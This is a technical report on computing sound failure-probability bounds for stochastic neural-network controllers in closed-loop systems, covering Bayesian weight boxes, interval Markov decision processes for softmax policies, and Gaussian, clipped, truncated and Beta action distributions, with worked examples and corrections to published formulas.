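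Finally, the bound leaves out any weights outside the accepted boxes. In the 2021 experiments, more samples and wider boxes both improved the result, although boxes that are too wide make bound propagation too loose. With a Gaussian posterior, a larger network needs a wider box to hold the same share of the mass. A model with 50 hidden neurons, four state variables and two actions has 554 weights and biases, so a single box that holds 90% of their mass must extend about 3.7 standard deviations either side of each mean (own calculation). The loss from uncovered weights also compounds, because each step multiplies the covered mass by the value of the next cell.

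### Tighter bounds for a single step

Most of the computation goes into repeatedly bounding the behavior of a network with random weights over a range of inputs. Better methods for this task could be used directly in the recursion.

The growing boxes of Batten and colleagues are the easiest to add. The original algorithm uses one box width everywhere, although the best width varies from cell to cell. For one image, using the gradient to guide the growth raised the verified mass from 36.5% to 97.8%. Calculating the gradient added at most 3.3% to the running time. But every method they tested verified 0.0% on large networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

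Berrada and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, use Lagrangian duality instead of collecting boxes. Ordinary duality assigns each constraint a numerical multiplier that penalizes violations, and any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. Their method replaces these numbers with functions, so the penalty can depend on the values inside the network. The best functions would give the exact answer, and simpler ones still give a bound. According to *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025), the framework also handles random inputs, which would be useful for a closed loop with noise. Wicker and colleagues describe its bounds as tighter than their own, but say the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

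Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) object in *BNN-DP* that this method cuts off each Gaussian weight distribution at a few standard deviations and ignores the rest. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, a cut at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior probability. This is a serious flaw for an unaltered BNN. But a recalibrated controller rejects all weight draws outside a box, so its posterior really is truncated, and the objection does not apply if the cut matches the box.

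BNN-DP itself bounds the network's average output over the whole posterior, not the mass of safe weights. It treats the layers as though they were time steps and works backwards from the last one. For fixed inputs to a layer, the value z arriving at a neuron is Gaussian, with some mean μ and standard deviation s, and its average after the ReLU function has a closed form:

E[max(z, 0)] = μ Φ(μ/s) + s φ(μ/s)

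where Φ and φ are the standard Gaussian distribution function and density. BNN-DP encloses this expression between linear functions and passes them back to the layer before. The formula also shows why proving the mean network safe doesn't prove an averaged decision safe. With μ = 0 and s = 1, the neuron's average output is 0.40, while the mean network would give 0.

On a robot-arm dataset, BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, bounded the average output of a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons to an interval of width 0.040 when inputs could vary by 0.01. The method of Berrada and colleagues gave a width of 24.7, even when it ignored everything beyond three standard deviations. With three hidden layers, the width of the BNN-DP interval grew to 69.5 for much smaller input changes, which is far too wide to be useful.

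When a controller uses the mean action over the whole posterior, a verifier can apply these bounds to the action in each cell and then treat the closed loop like any other with a fixed controller.

The same idea might improve the recursion for controllers that redraw their weights at every step. The method of Adams and colleagues can also bound the average of other functions of the output that have linear bounds. The recursion needs the average of K_{k+1} at the next state, which is such a function once the state space is divided into cells. Bounding this average directly would account for the whole posterior instead of only the accepted boxes. No published study appears to have tried this.

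### Successors since 2025

Recent work on probability bounds for neural networks is mostly about random inputs to networks with fixed weights. *BaB-prob* (2025) uses branch-and-bound and splits the problem by the neurons' input values. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) cites the reach-avoid work but, like *BaB-prob*, addresses random inputs.

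One could try to apply such methods to a BNN by treating its weights as extra random inputs. This works well for a single known state and one random layer, because the output of a ReLU network is then piecewise linear in the random weights. With two or more random layers, the weights multiply each other, and Batten and colleagues give these products as the reason exact methods for standard networks don't carry over to BNNs. A whole cell of states causes the same difficulty even with one random layer, because the weights then multiply unknown inputs.

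No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have extended the weight-box recursion or applied it to a BNN controller.

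## Computed bounds for policies that sample from a list of actions

Without environmental noise, a policy that samples from a short list of actions can send the system from any given state to only a few next states, one per action. Bacci and Parker use this fact to compute a sound upper bound on the probability that a system with known equations fails within k steps. Their controllers are ReLU networks with fixed weights that give each action a score, called a logit, and sample from the softmax of these scores. Gaussian policies have infinitely many possible next states and need other methods.

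For a single starting state, a program can simulate every possible run and add up the probabilities of those that fail. With three actions and six steps, there are 3⁶, or 729, runs. But a safety proof has to cover a whole region of starting states, and the action probabilities differ from one state to the next. The class of tools that Marzari and colleagues call the most mature avoids this problem by checking only one decision at a time, not what happens afterwards.

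Systems with finitely many states are easier too, because a program can run the network in every reachable state and record the exact action probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds a Markov chain from these probabilities, without encoding the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). It also describes an earlier tool that handled stochastic policies by always taking the most probable action, so the tool was effectively verifying a different controller.

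### Building a finite model

Bacci and Parker group the continuous states into polyhedra, which they call abstract states. A fixed list of directions, the template, determines the shapes. Directions along the axes give rectangles, and adding the diagonals gives octagons. Starting from polyhedra that cover all the initial states, the method repeats these steps:

1. Compute a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each action over all states in the polyhedron.
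2. If the gap between the limits exceeds a threshold φ for any action, split the polyhedron and go back to step 1 for each part.
3. For each part and each action, compute a polyhedron that contains every possible next state.
4. Add these polyhedra to the model, label each transition with the limits on its probability, and continue until the model covers k steps.

The result is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), a finite model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. The earlier *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) did not need intervals because it covers deterministic policies with faulty actuators, where an action fails with the same probability in every state. A stochastic policy's action probabilities vary from state to state within a polyhedron, so a single number cannot describe them.

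Robust value iteration then computes the bound by assuming the worst about everything the model leaves open. Let U_k(q) be the failure bound for the polyhedron q with k steps left. It is 1 if q contains any unsafe state. Otherwise U_0(q) = 0, and for larger k

U_k(q) = max_j max_p Σ_a p(a) · U_{k−1}(q_{j,a})

Here j runs over the parts of q, and q_{j,a} is the polyhedron that contains all next states from part j under action a. The inner maximum is over every probability distribution p that respects the limits for part j. The algorithm finds it without optimization software by giving every action its lower limit and then assigning the remaining probability, starting with the action whose next polyhedron has the highest failure bound.

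Suppose a car can brake or accelerate. This example is invented, and the calculations here and below are this report's own. In some polyhedron, the probability of braking is between 0.5 and 0.881, so the probability of accelerating is between 0.119 and 0.5. Braking leads to a polyhedron with a failure bound of 0.1, and accelerating leads to one with a bound of 0.3. In the worst case, the car accelerates with probability 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2.

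### Why the bound holds

For every state x in q, U_k(q) is at least p_k(x), the true probability of failing within k steps. The proof is by induction on k.

With no steps left, p₀(x) is 1 only if x is unsafe, and in that case U₀(q) is also 1. Suppose the claim holds for k − 1 steps. If q contains an unsafe state, its bound is 1, so the claim holds. Otherwise x lies in some part j of q, and each action a leads from x to a state inside q_{j,a}, where the bound is at least the true risk by assumption. The policy's probabilities at x lie within the limits and add up to 1, so they form one of the distributions that the inner maximum ranges over. The maximum is therefore at least the true average risk, p_k(x).

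The published proof makes a mistake at this last point by setting every transition probability to its upper limit, since these limits generally add up to more than 1. In the car example, they add up to 1.381 and would give a "bound" of 0.238, which no distribution within the limits can produce. The theorem still holds, because the proof works if the policy's actual probabilities are used instead.

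### From logits to probabilities

To bound the action probabilities, Bacci and Parker encode the network as a MILP, much as Lechner and colleagues do, except that the weights are known constants. Linear constraints cannot express the exponentials in softmax, so the encoding stops at the logits. They then solve two MILPs per action to find the lowest and highest value of each logit over the polyhedron.

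Let the logit zᵢ of action i lie between lᵢ and uᵢ. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of z₁ gives

p₁ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠1} e^{zᵢ − z₁})

This probability rises with z₁ and falls as any other logit rises. It is therefore highest when z₁ is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits:

highest p₁ = e^{u₁} / (e^{u₁} + Σ_{i≠1} e^{lᵢ})

lowest p₁ = e^{l₁} / (e^{l₁} + Σ_{i≠1} e^{uᵢ})

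Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) give equivalent formulas in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. In the car example, if the logit for braking lies in [1, 2] and the logit for accelerating lies in [0, 1], the probability of braking ranges from e/(e + e), or 0.5, to e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.881.

Bacci and Parker print a different formula. Its upper limit uses 1 − lᵢ for the other actions, where it should use lᵢ. Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), includes this work and prints the same formula. With it, the upper limit in the example becomes e²/(e² + e), or 0.731. The lower limit, computed in the analogous way, is e/(e + 1), which is also 0.731. The formula would therefore give the probability as exactly 0.731, when it can be anything from 0.5 to 0.881.

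The printed upper limit can be too low whenever some lᵢ is below 0.5, which includes every negative logit. The "1 −" would make sense for the probabilities of two actions, so it may be left over from an earlier version. If the code contains the same error, the published failure bounds may be too low. This would be easy to check because the method already samples the network's probabilities inside each polyhedron, and if the error is present, some of those samples would fall outside the computed limits.

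### Bounding the logits together

Even the correct formulas give looser bounds than necessary, because they treat the logits as independent although they all depend on the same state. Suppose the car's state is a number t between 0 and 1, the logit for braking is 1 + t, and the logit for accelerating is max(0, 2t − 1). Their ranges are again [1, 2] and [0, 1]. But when the logit for braking is 2, the logit for accelerating is 1, not 0. They always differ by 1 to 1.5, so the true probability of braking lies between 0.731 and 0.818. With these limits, the car's failure bound falls from 0.2 to 0.154.

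The solver can get tighter ranges by bounding the differences between logits directly. Only the objective changes, since a difference of two logits is still linear in the last hidden layer. Wei and colleagues write their formulas in terms of these differences and note that tighter ranges for them may be available. With two actions, this takes two MILPs instead of the four needed to bound each logit separately, and it gives the exact range of the probabilities. With three actions, both approaches take six. Bounding every difference requires more MILPs only when there are four or more actions, for example 90 instead of 20 with ten actions.

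With three or more actions, the bounds remain somewhat loose because the differences may reach their extremes in different states. The upper limit can still be exact. The logarithm of p₁ is minus the log-sum-exp of the differences, and log-sum-exp is convex, so maximizing p₁ means minimizing a convex function under the MILP's constraints. Solvers for mixed-integer convex problems can do this, though more slowly. Finding the lowest p₁ is harder because it means maximizing a convex function.

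The main results of Wei and colleagues are convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds on the softmax probability. Minimizing one of the convex bounds under the network's constraints gives a valid lower limit on that probability. Wei and colleagues prove that their bounds are at least as tight as the linear bounds from earlier work on transformers. Their best lower bound uses log-sum-exp, and in some settings its average gap to the true value was less than a third of the gap left by their simpler nonlinear bound.

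Value iteration also loses precision when it combines the limits on each action's probability. Suppose three actions have logits in [0, 1] and lead to failure bounds of 1, 0.5 and 0. Each probability then lies between 0.155 and 0.576, and the worst distribution within these limits gives a bound of 0.710. No logits in [0, 1] produce that distribution. The highest bound they can produce is 0.682, when the most dangerous action's logit is 1 and the other two are 0.

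*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) presents a method for computing such extremes exactly, for use in verifying transformers. The risk is a ratio of two linear functions of the exponentials, so its maximum lies at a corner of the box of logits. The method still starts from separate ranges for the logits, and according to *Vertex-Softmax*, tighter bounds require more information, such as correlations between the logits. For a policy with a few actions, bounding the differences between logits seems the better first step. No published study appears to have tried any of these improvements on an IMDP.

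### Choosing where to split

A large polyhedron may contain states in which the car nearly always brakes and others in which it nearly always accelerates. The lower and upper limits on each action's probability are then close to 0 and 1, so value iteration can use almost any probabilities. Smaller polyhedra give narrower limits, but every split adds new polyhedra at all later steps. The threshold φ controls this trade-off.

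To save time, the method first samples points in the polyhedron and runs the network on them. The range of the sampled probabilities is never wider than the true range, so if they differ by more than φ, the method splits the polyhedron without solving the MILPs. Otherwise, it solves the MILPs to find out whether a split is necessary.

It then looks for a straight cut that separates high from low probabilities. It takes the action with the widest range, rescales its sampled probabilities to run from 0 to 1, and sorts the m sample points along each direction in the template. For each possible cut, it labels the points before the cut yᵢ = 1 and those after it yᵢ = 0, and compares these labels with the probabilities ỹᵢ by the binary cross-entropy

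H = −(1/m) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log ỹᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ỹᵢ) ]

The method chooses the cut with the lowest H. Suppose four points in a row have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Without the rescaling, a cut in the middle gives H = 0.164, while a cut after the first or third point gives 0.511, so the method chooses the middle cut. If the probabilities rise along a direction instead of falling, the method finds the same cut using the opposite direction. Rectangles and octagons include both directions.

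If most samples have nearly the same probability, the few that differ would hardly affect H, so the method gives more weight to rare values. It also enforces a minimum thickness for each slice, because a curved boundary that matches none of the template's directions could otherwise produce a long series of very thin polyhedra. The proof holds for any choice of splits.

A small φ does not keep the bound tight over many steps. If the probability of an action lies between 0.6 and 0.9, a range of 0.3, then the probability of choosing it seven times in a row lies between 0.028 and 0.478, a range of 0.45. Bacci is therefore wrong to write that if the range is below φ at every step, the range for a path of k steps is below φᵏ. In this example, 0.3⁷ is about 0.0002.

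### Three benchmarks

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three small systems, with policies trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the first, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. In the second, a car follows another car and chooses between two actions. In the third, the policy can push a pendulum left, push it right or do nothing.

The table shows some of the results. "Merging" means that when a new polyhedron lies entirely inside one the method has already visited, it uses the old one instead. The ball's results are for the larger of two sets of starting states.

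| System and steps | φ | Shape | Merging | Polyhedra | Failure bound | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball, 20 | 0.1 | rectangle | yes | 1,727 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, 20 | 0.1 | rectangle | no | 18,890 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, 20 | 0.1 | octagon | yes | 2,489 | 0.0 | 33 |
| Ball, 20 | 0.1 | octagon | no | 13,437 | 0.0 | 111 |
| Car, 7 | 0.5 | rectangle | yes | 593 | 0.62 | 29 |
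| Car, 7 | 0.5 | rectangle | no | 3,981 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Car, 7 | 0.33 | rectangle | yes | 1,522 | 0.084 | 85 |
| Car, 7 | 0.33 | rectangle | no | 11,334 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Car, 7 | 0.33 | octagon | no | 7,609 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum, 6 | 0.5 | rectangle | yes | 1,494 | 0.057 | 71 |
| Pendulum, 6 | 0.5 | rectangle | no | 5,436 | 0.057 | 69 |

These are all upper bounds, so if the rows for the car describe the same controller and starting states, the lowest one applies, and the car fails within seven steps with a probability of at most 0.031. The bound of 0.62 is then higher only because it comes from a coarser model. The results include no lower bounds or simulated failure rates, so it is unclear how far 0.031 is above the true probability.

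Merging explains the worst figures. It is sound, because the larger polyhedron contains every state of the smaller one, but the smaller one takes on the larger one's risk. For the ball with rectangles, this raised the bound from 0.006 to 0.63. Bacci attributes this to a few very large polyhedra that absorbed most of the others. Whenever one of them touched an unsafe state, the high risk spread back through the model. The refinement step did not split these polyhedra because the action probabilities inside them varied by less than φ, and it does not check how much the risk varies. Bacci suggests refining by the failure bounds as future work, which seems the most promising change.

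Choosing the template based on the policy was less successful. For the car, Bacci tilted the octagon's directions to follow the boundary between braking and accelerating. In a test on one region of the state space, this reduced the number of polyhedra from 334 to 25. But with merging and φ = 0.33, the failure bound was 0.47, compared with 0.078 for ordinary octagons. The adjusted template produced large polyhedra, which absorbed their neighbors.

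### What drives the running time

The number of polyhedra matters most, and it depends on the number of actions, the horizon and φ. Without splitting or merging, two actions over seven steps would produce at most 255 polyhedra from one starting polyhedron. The car's runs without merging produced between 2,662 and 11,334 polyhedra, so splitting increased the number by a factor of at least 10 to 44 (own calculation). The ball's model produces far fewer than the two million polyhedra possible with two actions over 20 steps, presumably because both actions have the same effect while the ball is out of the paddle's reach.

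Each polyhedron also requires solving several MILPs, which is slow. Bacci notes that the method used for the faulty actuators, which bounds the network by branch-and-bound, is orders of magnitude faster. That method has a simpler task, since it only has to find which action has the highest score.

The pendulum's equations are nonlinear, so the method also has to cut each polyhedron into small pieces and approximate the motion in each. Merging reduced the number of polyhedra by almost three quarters but saved no time. Six steps took 69 minutes, and seven exceeded the three-hour limit. With three actions, each extra step roughly triples the work, so seven steps would take about 207 minutes and 20 steps about 600 years (own calculation). Merging more polyhedra would shorten this but could make the bounds much looser.

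For a deterministic policy, merging can also reveal an invariant, which extends the proof to unlimited time. Bacci considers an invariant highly unlikely for a stochastic policy, because it would have to contain the results of every action, including the worst ones. The bounds therefore apply only up to the stated number of steps.

### What a failure bound of 0.0 means

Softmax policies usually lack sure safety, yet several of the ball's bounds are printed as 0.0.

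One explanation is that no sequence of actions can make the ball stop within 20 steps. The computed bound is exactly zero only if no path through the model reaches an unsafe polyhedron, and the model contains paths for every sequence of actions because softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. An exact zero would therefore prove that the system is certain to stay safe for 20 steps under any policy with the same two actions, even an untrained one, so it would not show how well this controller has learned its task. The three-torque pendulum in the first section is likewise safe for its first 15 steps, whatever actions the policy chooses.

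The other explanation is rounding. The table prints one of the ball's bounds as 0.006, so if it rounds to three decimals, a bound of 0.0004 would appear as 0.0, even though it would still allow 400 failures in a million runs. The printed results don't show which explanation is right, but searching the finished model for any path to an unsafe polyhedron would.

In single-precision arithmetic, the exponential in softmax rounds to exactly zero for any action whose logit is more than about 104 below the highest. A controller that samples with this arithmetic would never choose such an action, so it could have sure safety even though the softmax formula gives every action a positive probability. A proof that relies on this would have to model the software's rounding as well as the network.

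### Training the policy on regions instead of states

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, avoid the softmax problem by training the network on regions of the state space instead of on individual states. They divide the continuous state space into finitely many of these regions, which they call decision units. All states in a unit then have the same action probabilities, and one ordinary run of the network computes them exactly, without MILP, bounds on logits or splitting to narrow a range.

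Zhang, one of the paper's authors, explains elsewhere that a network trained in this way can be treated as a black box. The verifier only has to overestimate the system's movement. A region of possible next states may overlap several units, so the model must still allow for more than one possibility. Each possibility has known probabilities, so an ordinary Markov decision process is enough, as in the 2020 work on faulty actuators.

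Yang and colleagues compute two kinds of upper bound on the failure probability and reuse abstract states, based on the decision units, to limit the model's size. They report tighter bounds over longer horizons, with less computation, than the state-of-the-art method. This addresses the main weakness of the IMDP approach, whose pendulum model became too large after six steps. A policy trained on units is a different controller from one trained on exact states, so if each method verified its own policy in the comparison, a lower bound could partly reflect a safer policy instead of a tighter analysis.

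The approach also cannot verify a policy already trained in the usual way. The action probabilities jump at the border between two units, and a controller with large units cannot respond to small changes within one. Smaller units reduce this problem, but in a grid over four state variables, halving the width of the units produces 16 times as many.

Little other work deals with this problem. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) concerns random environments. For stochastic policies in deterministic systems, it cites only the work of Bacci and Parker and that of Yang and colleagues.

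## Bounds for Gaussian policies, whose actions have no limit

Policies for continuous actions, such as torques, usually sample from a Gaussian whose mean comes from a neural network. PPO normally trains such policies, while soft actor-critic (SAC) squashes the Gaussian into a fixed range. An action sampled from an unsquashed Gaussian could be any number, so the set of possible next states usually includes every state. Worst-case reachability tools therefore can't prove anything about an unsquashed policy, however unlikely failure is.

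The unstable system from the section on weight boxes shows what a verifier can do instead (all figures for this example are this report's own calculations). Let

x′ = 1.2x + u, with u = −x + 0.18z

where z is a standard Gaussian number, drawn afresh at every step. Runs start with |x| at most 0.5, states with |x| of 1 or more are unsafe, and a run lasts 100 steps. Substituting u gives x′ = 0.2x + 0.18z, which is simple enough to solve directly. From the worst starting state, the policy fails with a probability of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. Over unlimited time it is certain to fail, after about 11 days on average at 20 steps per second, so any useful bound for the unaltered policy has to specify a number of steps.

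### Cutting off the tails

The simplest remedy is to prove that the system is safe under moderate actions and to count every extreme action as a failure. Suppose the action has d components with means μᵢ(x) and standard deviations σᵢ(x), the run lasts N steps, and the total probability to be written off is δ. The cut then lies cσᵢ(x) either side of each mean, with

c = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ / (2dN))

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. Each component falls outside its range with probability δ/(dN) per step. Adding this up over all components and steps gives at most δ. If a reachability tool proves that every run within the cut is safe, the policy fails with a probability of at most δ. The controller doesn't change, so this guarantee concerns the trained policy.

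For one action component, 100 steps and a budget of 0.001, c is 4.42. It grows slowly, reaching 4.82 for a robot arm with seven joints and 5.33 for one component over 10,000 steps (own calculation).

In the example, |x| stays below 0.995 if every draw is within 4.42 standard deviations of the mean, so the failure probability is at most 0.001. Raising the cutoff to 4.44, the largest value for which the proof works, lowers the bound to 8.8 × 10⁻⁴. This is still 160 times the true failure probability, because the tool must cover the case where the draw at every step is more than four standard deviations from the mean in the same direction.

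The overestimate is worse in systems that correct errors slowly. For x′ = ax + σz, the worst-case range extends to cσ/(1 − a), while the long-run standard deviation of x is σ/√(1 − a²). With c = 4.42, the range extends to 5.4 standard deviations when a = 0.2 and to 28 when a = 0.95 (own calculation).

Existing tools could run this check by treating the policy's noise as a bounded disturbance, but the range would be wide. For a policy with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be ±0.442, over 4,000 times the error in the model-car benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe.

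### Dividing the actions into cells

A verifier can get a tighter bound by using the probabilities of the moderate actions too. It divides the action range into cells and integrates the Gaussian over each. For a cell from a to b, the probability is

P = Φ((b − μ)/σ) − Φ((a − μ)/σ)

Over a region of states, μ and σ vary, but bound propagation gives a range for each. The limits on P then follow from a few evaluations (own derivation). For any σ, P is highest when μ is as close as possible to the middle of the cell and lowest when μ is as far away as possible. The lowest P occurs at one end of the range of σ. So does the highest, unless μ lies outside the cell and the range of σ includes

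σ* = √( (B² − A²) / (2 ln(B/A)) )

where A and B are the distances from μ to the nearer and the farther edge. In that case P is highest at σ*.

These limits can replace the limits on single actions in the IMDP of Bacci and Parker. Each cell's successor polyhedron must then contain every state that an action in the cell can reach from the region in one step. *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also divides continuous actions into boxes, but it only requires the actions in a box to have similar effects, which is not enough for a sound bound.

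In the example, one cell contains the states from 0.4 to 0.5 and the actions from −0.5 to −0.3. From these states, the policy chooses an action in the cell with probability between 0.367 and 0.422, and the next state then lies between −0.02 and 0.3. The bounds quickly become useless as the region of states widens. If the state can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, the action −0.5 could lead anywhere from −1.1 to 0.1. The policy mostly chooses this action near x = 0.5, where it is harmless, but the cells don't record how the choice of action depends on the state within the region.

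Dividing up the noise z instead of the action preserves the connection. The action is μ(x) + σ(x)z, and a cell of z has the same probability in every state, so there is nothing to bound except the next states. In the example, two regions are enough:

- If |x| is at most 0.5, it stays there when |z| ≤ 2.22, and the next state is safe when |z| < 5.
- If |x| is between 0.5 and 1, it returns to the inner region when |z| ≤ 1.67, and the next state is safe when |z| < 4.44.

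Working backwards over 100 steps with these probabilities gives a failure bound of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times lower than the bound from cutting the tails. Smaller regions would bring the bound closer to the true value. This guarantee also applies to the trained policy.

The main drawback is the number of cells, which reaches 1.28 billion for a seven-jointed arm with 20 cells per joint. The outermost cells are also infinitely wide, so the verifier usually still has to count them as failures.

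One could instead train a policy that chooses from a finite list of actions. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019) gives each action component K equally spaced values. The methods of the previous section then apply, though to a different policy. The network's output layer grows only linearly with K, but a verifier has to consider the combinations of values, of which there are about 19 million for seven joints with eleven values each.

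### Motor limits and bounded distributions

Real motors have a maximum torque, and software usually clips any sampled action that exceeds it. If the limits are −h and h, clipping moves the tails of the Gaussian onto them:

P(u = h) = 1 − Φ((h − μ)/σ)  
P(u = −h) = Φ((−h − μ)/σ)

These probabilities can be large. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) fits a Gaussian to a target distribution concentrated near one limit. One fitting method puts 18.8% of the Gaussian's probability outside the permitted range, and another puts 3.3% there. Clipping is convenient for a verifier because each limit is a single known action and no cell is infinitely wide.

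*Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats clipping as part of the environment. On this view, clipping doesn't change the policy, so a guarantee for the clipped system is still about the trained policy.

Clipping gives a reachability tool a bounded set of next states but does not remove the bad runs. In the example, even a weak motor that keeps pushing the wrong way drives x from 0.5 past 1, so clipping alone gives no bound below 1. The two earlier bounds remain valid with a limit of ±1, since clipping only moves an action closer to its mean, −x. In a stable system, clipping can be enough to rule out bad runs. If x′ = 0.5x + u and the motor's limit is 0.4, |x| never exceeds 0.8 under any policy.

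Some policies have bounded actions by design. SAC's usual policy passes the Gaussian sample through the tanh function, which returns values between −1 and 1. The cell formula still works if artanh a and artanh b replace a and b, and dividing the noise z needs no change. Other policies use a Beta distribution, whose density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to x^(α−1)(1 − x)^(β−1). Its cell probabilities are differences of the incomplete beta function, which standard software computes. Code for the density itself needs a constant containing Γ(α + β), not the Γ(αβ) printed in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) or the Γ(α − β) printed in *Exciting Action* (2024).

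Proving that a system will always be safe is not much easier with a tanh-squashed Gaussian or a Beta distribution than with clipping. Their main advantage is in training. According to *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), training a Gaussian policy with clipped actions can set off a feedback loop, in which a wider spread produces more out-of-range samples, which widen the spread further. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) describes a drawback of each alternative. The input to tanh can grow without limit while the action hardly changes, and a Beta policy must be nearly deterministic to choose actions near a limit with high probability.

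A guarantee for a tanh or Beta policy applies to the trained policy if it was trained with that distribution. Replacing a Gaussian with either distribution after training creates a new controller.

### Truncating the distribution or using the mean

Truncation is the counterpart for actions of recalibrating the weights. The controller never applies an action outside an interval from a to b, and the density inside rises to make up for the lost tails. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, give the formulas. If the original Gaussian has density f and distribution function F, the truncated density is f(u)/(F(b) − F(a)), and a sample is

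u = F⁻¹( F(a) + y(F(b) − F(a)) )

with y uniform between 0 and 1. Clipping would put the lost probability on the two limits, whereas truncation spreads it over the whole interval.

Truncating the example policy at 4.4 standard deviations changes only about one action in 92,000, but it keeps |x| at or below 0.99 forever, so the system is surely safe. This guarantee is for the truncated policy, but the original policy behaves identically until it first draws an action beyond the cutoff, and proofs that cut off the tails rely on this fact.

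In more complicated systems, the safe interval depends on the state. Stolz and colleagues compute safe action sets by reachability analysis and train the truncated policy itself with PPO and SAC. Earlier work sampled from the truncated distribution but used the original distribution's log-probabilities and entropy in the training updates. When the safe sets were intervals, policies trained the earlier way struggled or failed on all three benchmarks, while those trained with the exact formulas achieved high returns. The paper's formula for the entropy of a distribution truncated to several separate intervals fails to weight the intervals by their probabilities. This error would affect training but not safety, and the benchmarks didn't use the formula.

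Rejecting samples outside a safe set can be slow when the set is not an interval, so Stolz and colleagues switch to a random walk inside the set after a fixed number of failed attempts (100 in their timing experiment). Finding the safe sets is harder and requires a model of the system. *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2024) also truncates a policy to actions that keep the next state safe, but leaves learning or approximating these sets to future work. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a safeguard that maps each action the policy chooses to a safe one, instead of truncating the policy.

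Using the mean action removes the randomness. The example becomes x′ = 0.2x, which is safe, and in general a standard tool for fixed controllers can verify the system. The result applies only if the deployed controller also uses the mean action.

| Method | Policy covered | Failure bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case reachability | trained | 1 |
| Tails cut at 4.44 standard deviations | trained | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ over 100 steps |
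| Two regions and noise cells | trained | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ over 100 steps |
| Clipping at ±1 alone | trained | 1 |
| Clipping at ±1 with noise cells | trained | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ over 100 steps |
| Truncation at 4.4 standard deviations | altered | 0 for unlimited time |
| Mean action | altered | 0 for unlimited time |

Truncation is the best option for a designer who can change the controller, because it keeps practically all of the policy's randomness and gives a stronger guarantee than any analysis of the untruncated policy.

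### What researchers have verified

No published study appears to have computed a sound bound on closed-loop failure for a policy that keeps sampling from an unaltered Gaussian, whether or not the samples are then clipped or squashed. Researchers have verified controllers that began as such policies, but only after changing them.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) proves reach-avoid probabilities of up to 99.9999% for controllers first trained with PPO. It defines the policy as deterministic, so all the randomness comes from environmental noise. The certificate is a function V of the state that is at most 1 at the start, at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states, and falls on average at each step until the system reaches the goal. The probability that a run becomes unsafe is then at most 1 − ρ. For ρ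 = 99.9999%, V would have to reach a million, which makes it too steep to check on a grid. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of V, which only has to reach 13.8.

If the verifier finds a violation, the learner adjusts both the certificate and the policy, so the final proof may concern a different network from the one PPO produced. The method took less than three minutes on average for systems with two state variables. For systems with four, it proved probabilities of up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. It also worked for most starting policies from SAC and three other algorithms, though no single group of settings worked for every benchmark.

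To bound the average of V, Badings and colleagues divide the noise into cells, multiply each cell's probability by the highest V in that cell, and add the results. The same step would work for the noise z in a Gaussian policy, but their method requires bounded noise, so a verifier would first have to cut off the Gaussian's tails.

Other work also uses fixed controllers. In the 2026 ARCH competition, a spacecraft docking controller was trained by reinforcement learning with tanh-limited actions, but the tools treated the network's output as the action. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (2022) analyses a policy trained with TD3, which trains deterministic policies. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) defines the policy as deterministic and offers statistical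 guarantees.

*SPoRt* (2025) comes closest to the missing result. It uses a modified form of PPO to train a task policy that stays close to a base policy, and reports violation probabilities per episode. Limiting the ratio between the two policies' action densities also limits how much more likely failure can become. If the task policy's density never exceeds the base policy's by more than 1%, any failure within 100 steps is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely as under the base policy (own calculation). Since *SPoRt* works without a model of the system, the base policy's failure probability has to come from data. The restriction also means that the task policy differs from the one ordinary PPO would train.

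### How mean and sampled actions differ at deployment

Verifying the mean action matters more because many designers switch off sampling at deployment. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, describe learning with noise and then deploying the deterministic version as common practice. On a quadruped robot, *SOMA* (2026) trains a Beta policy and uses its mode, the most probable action, at deployment.

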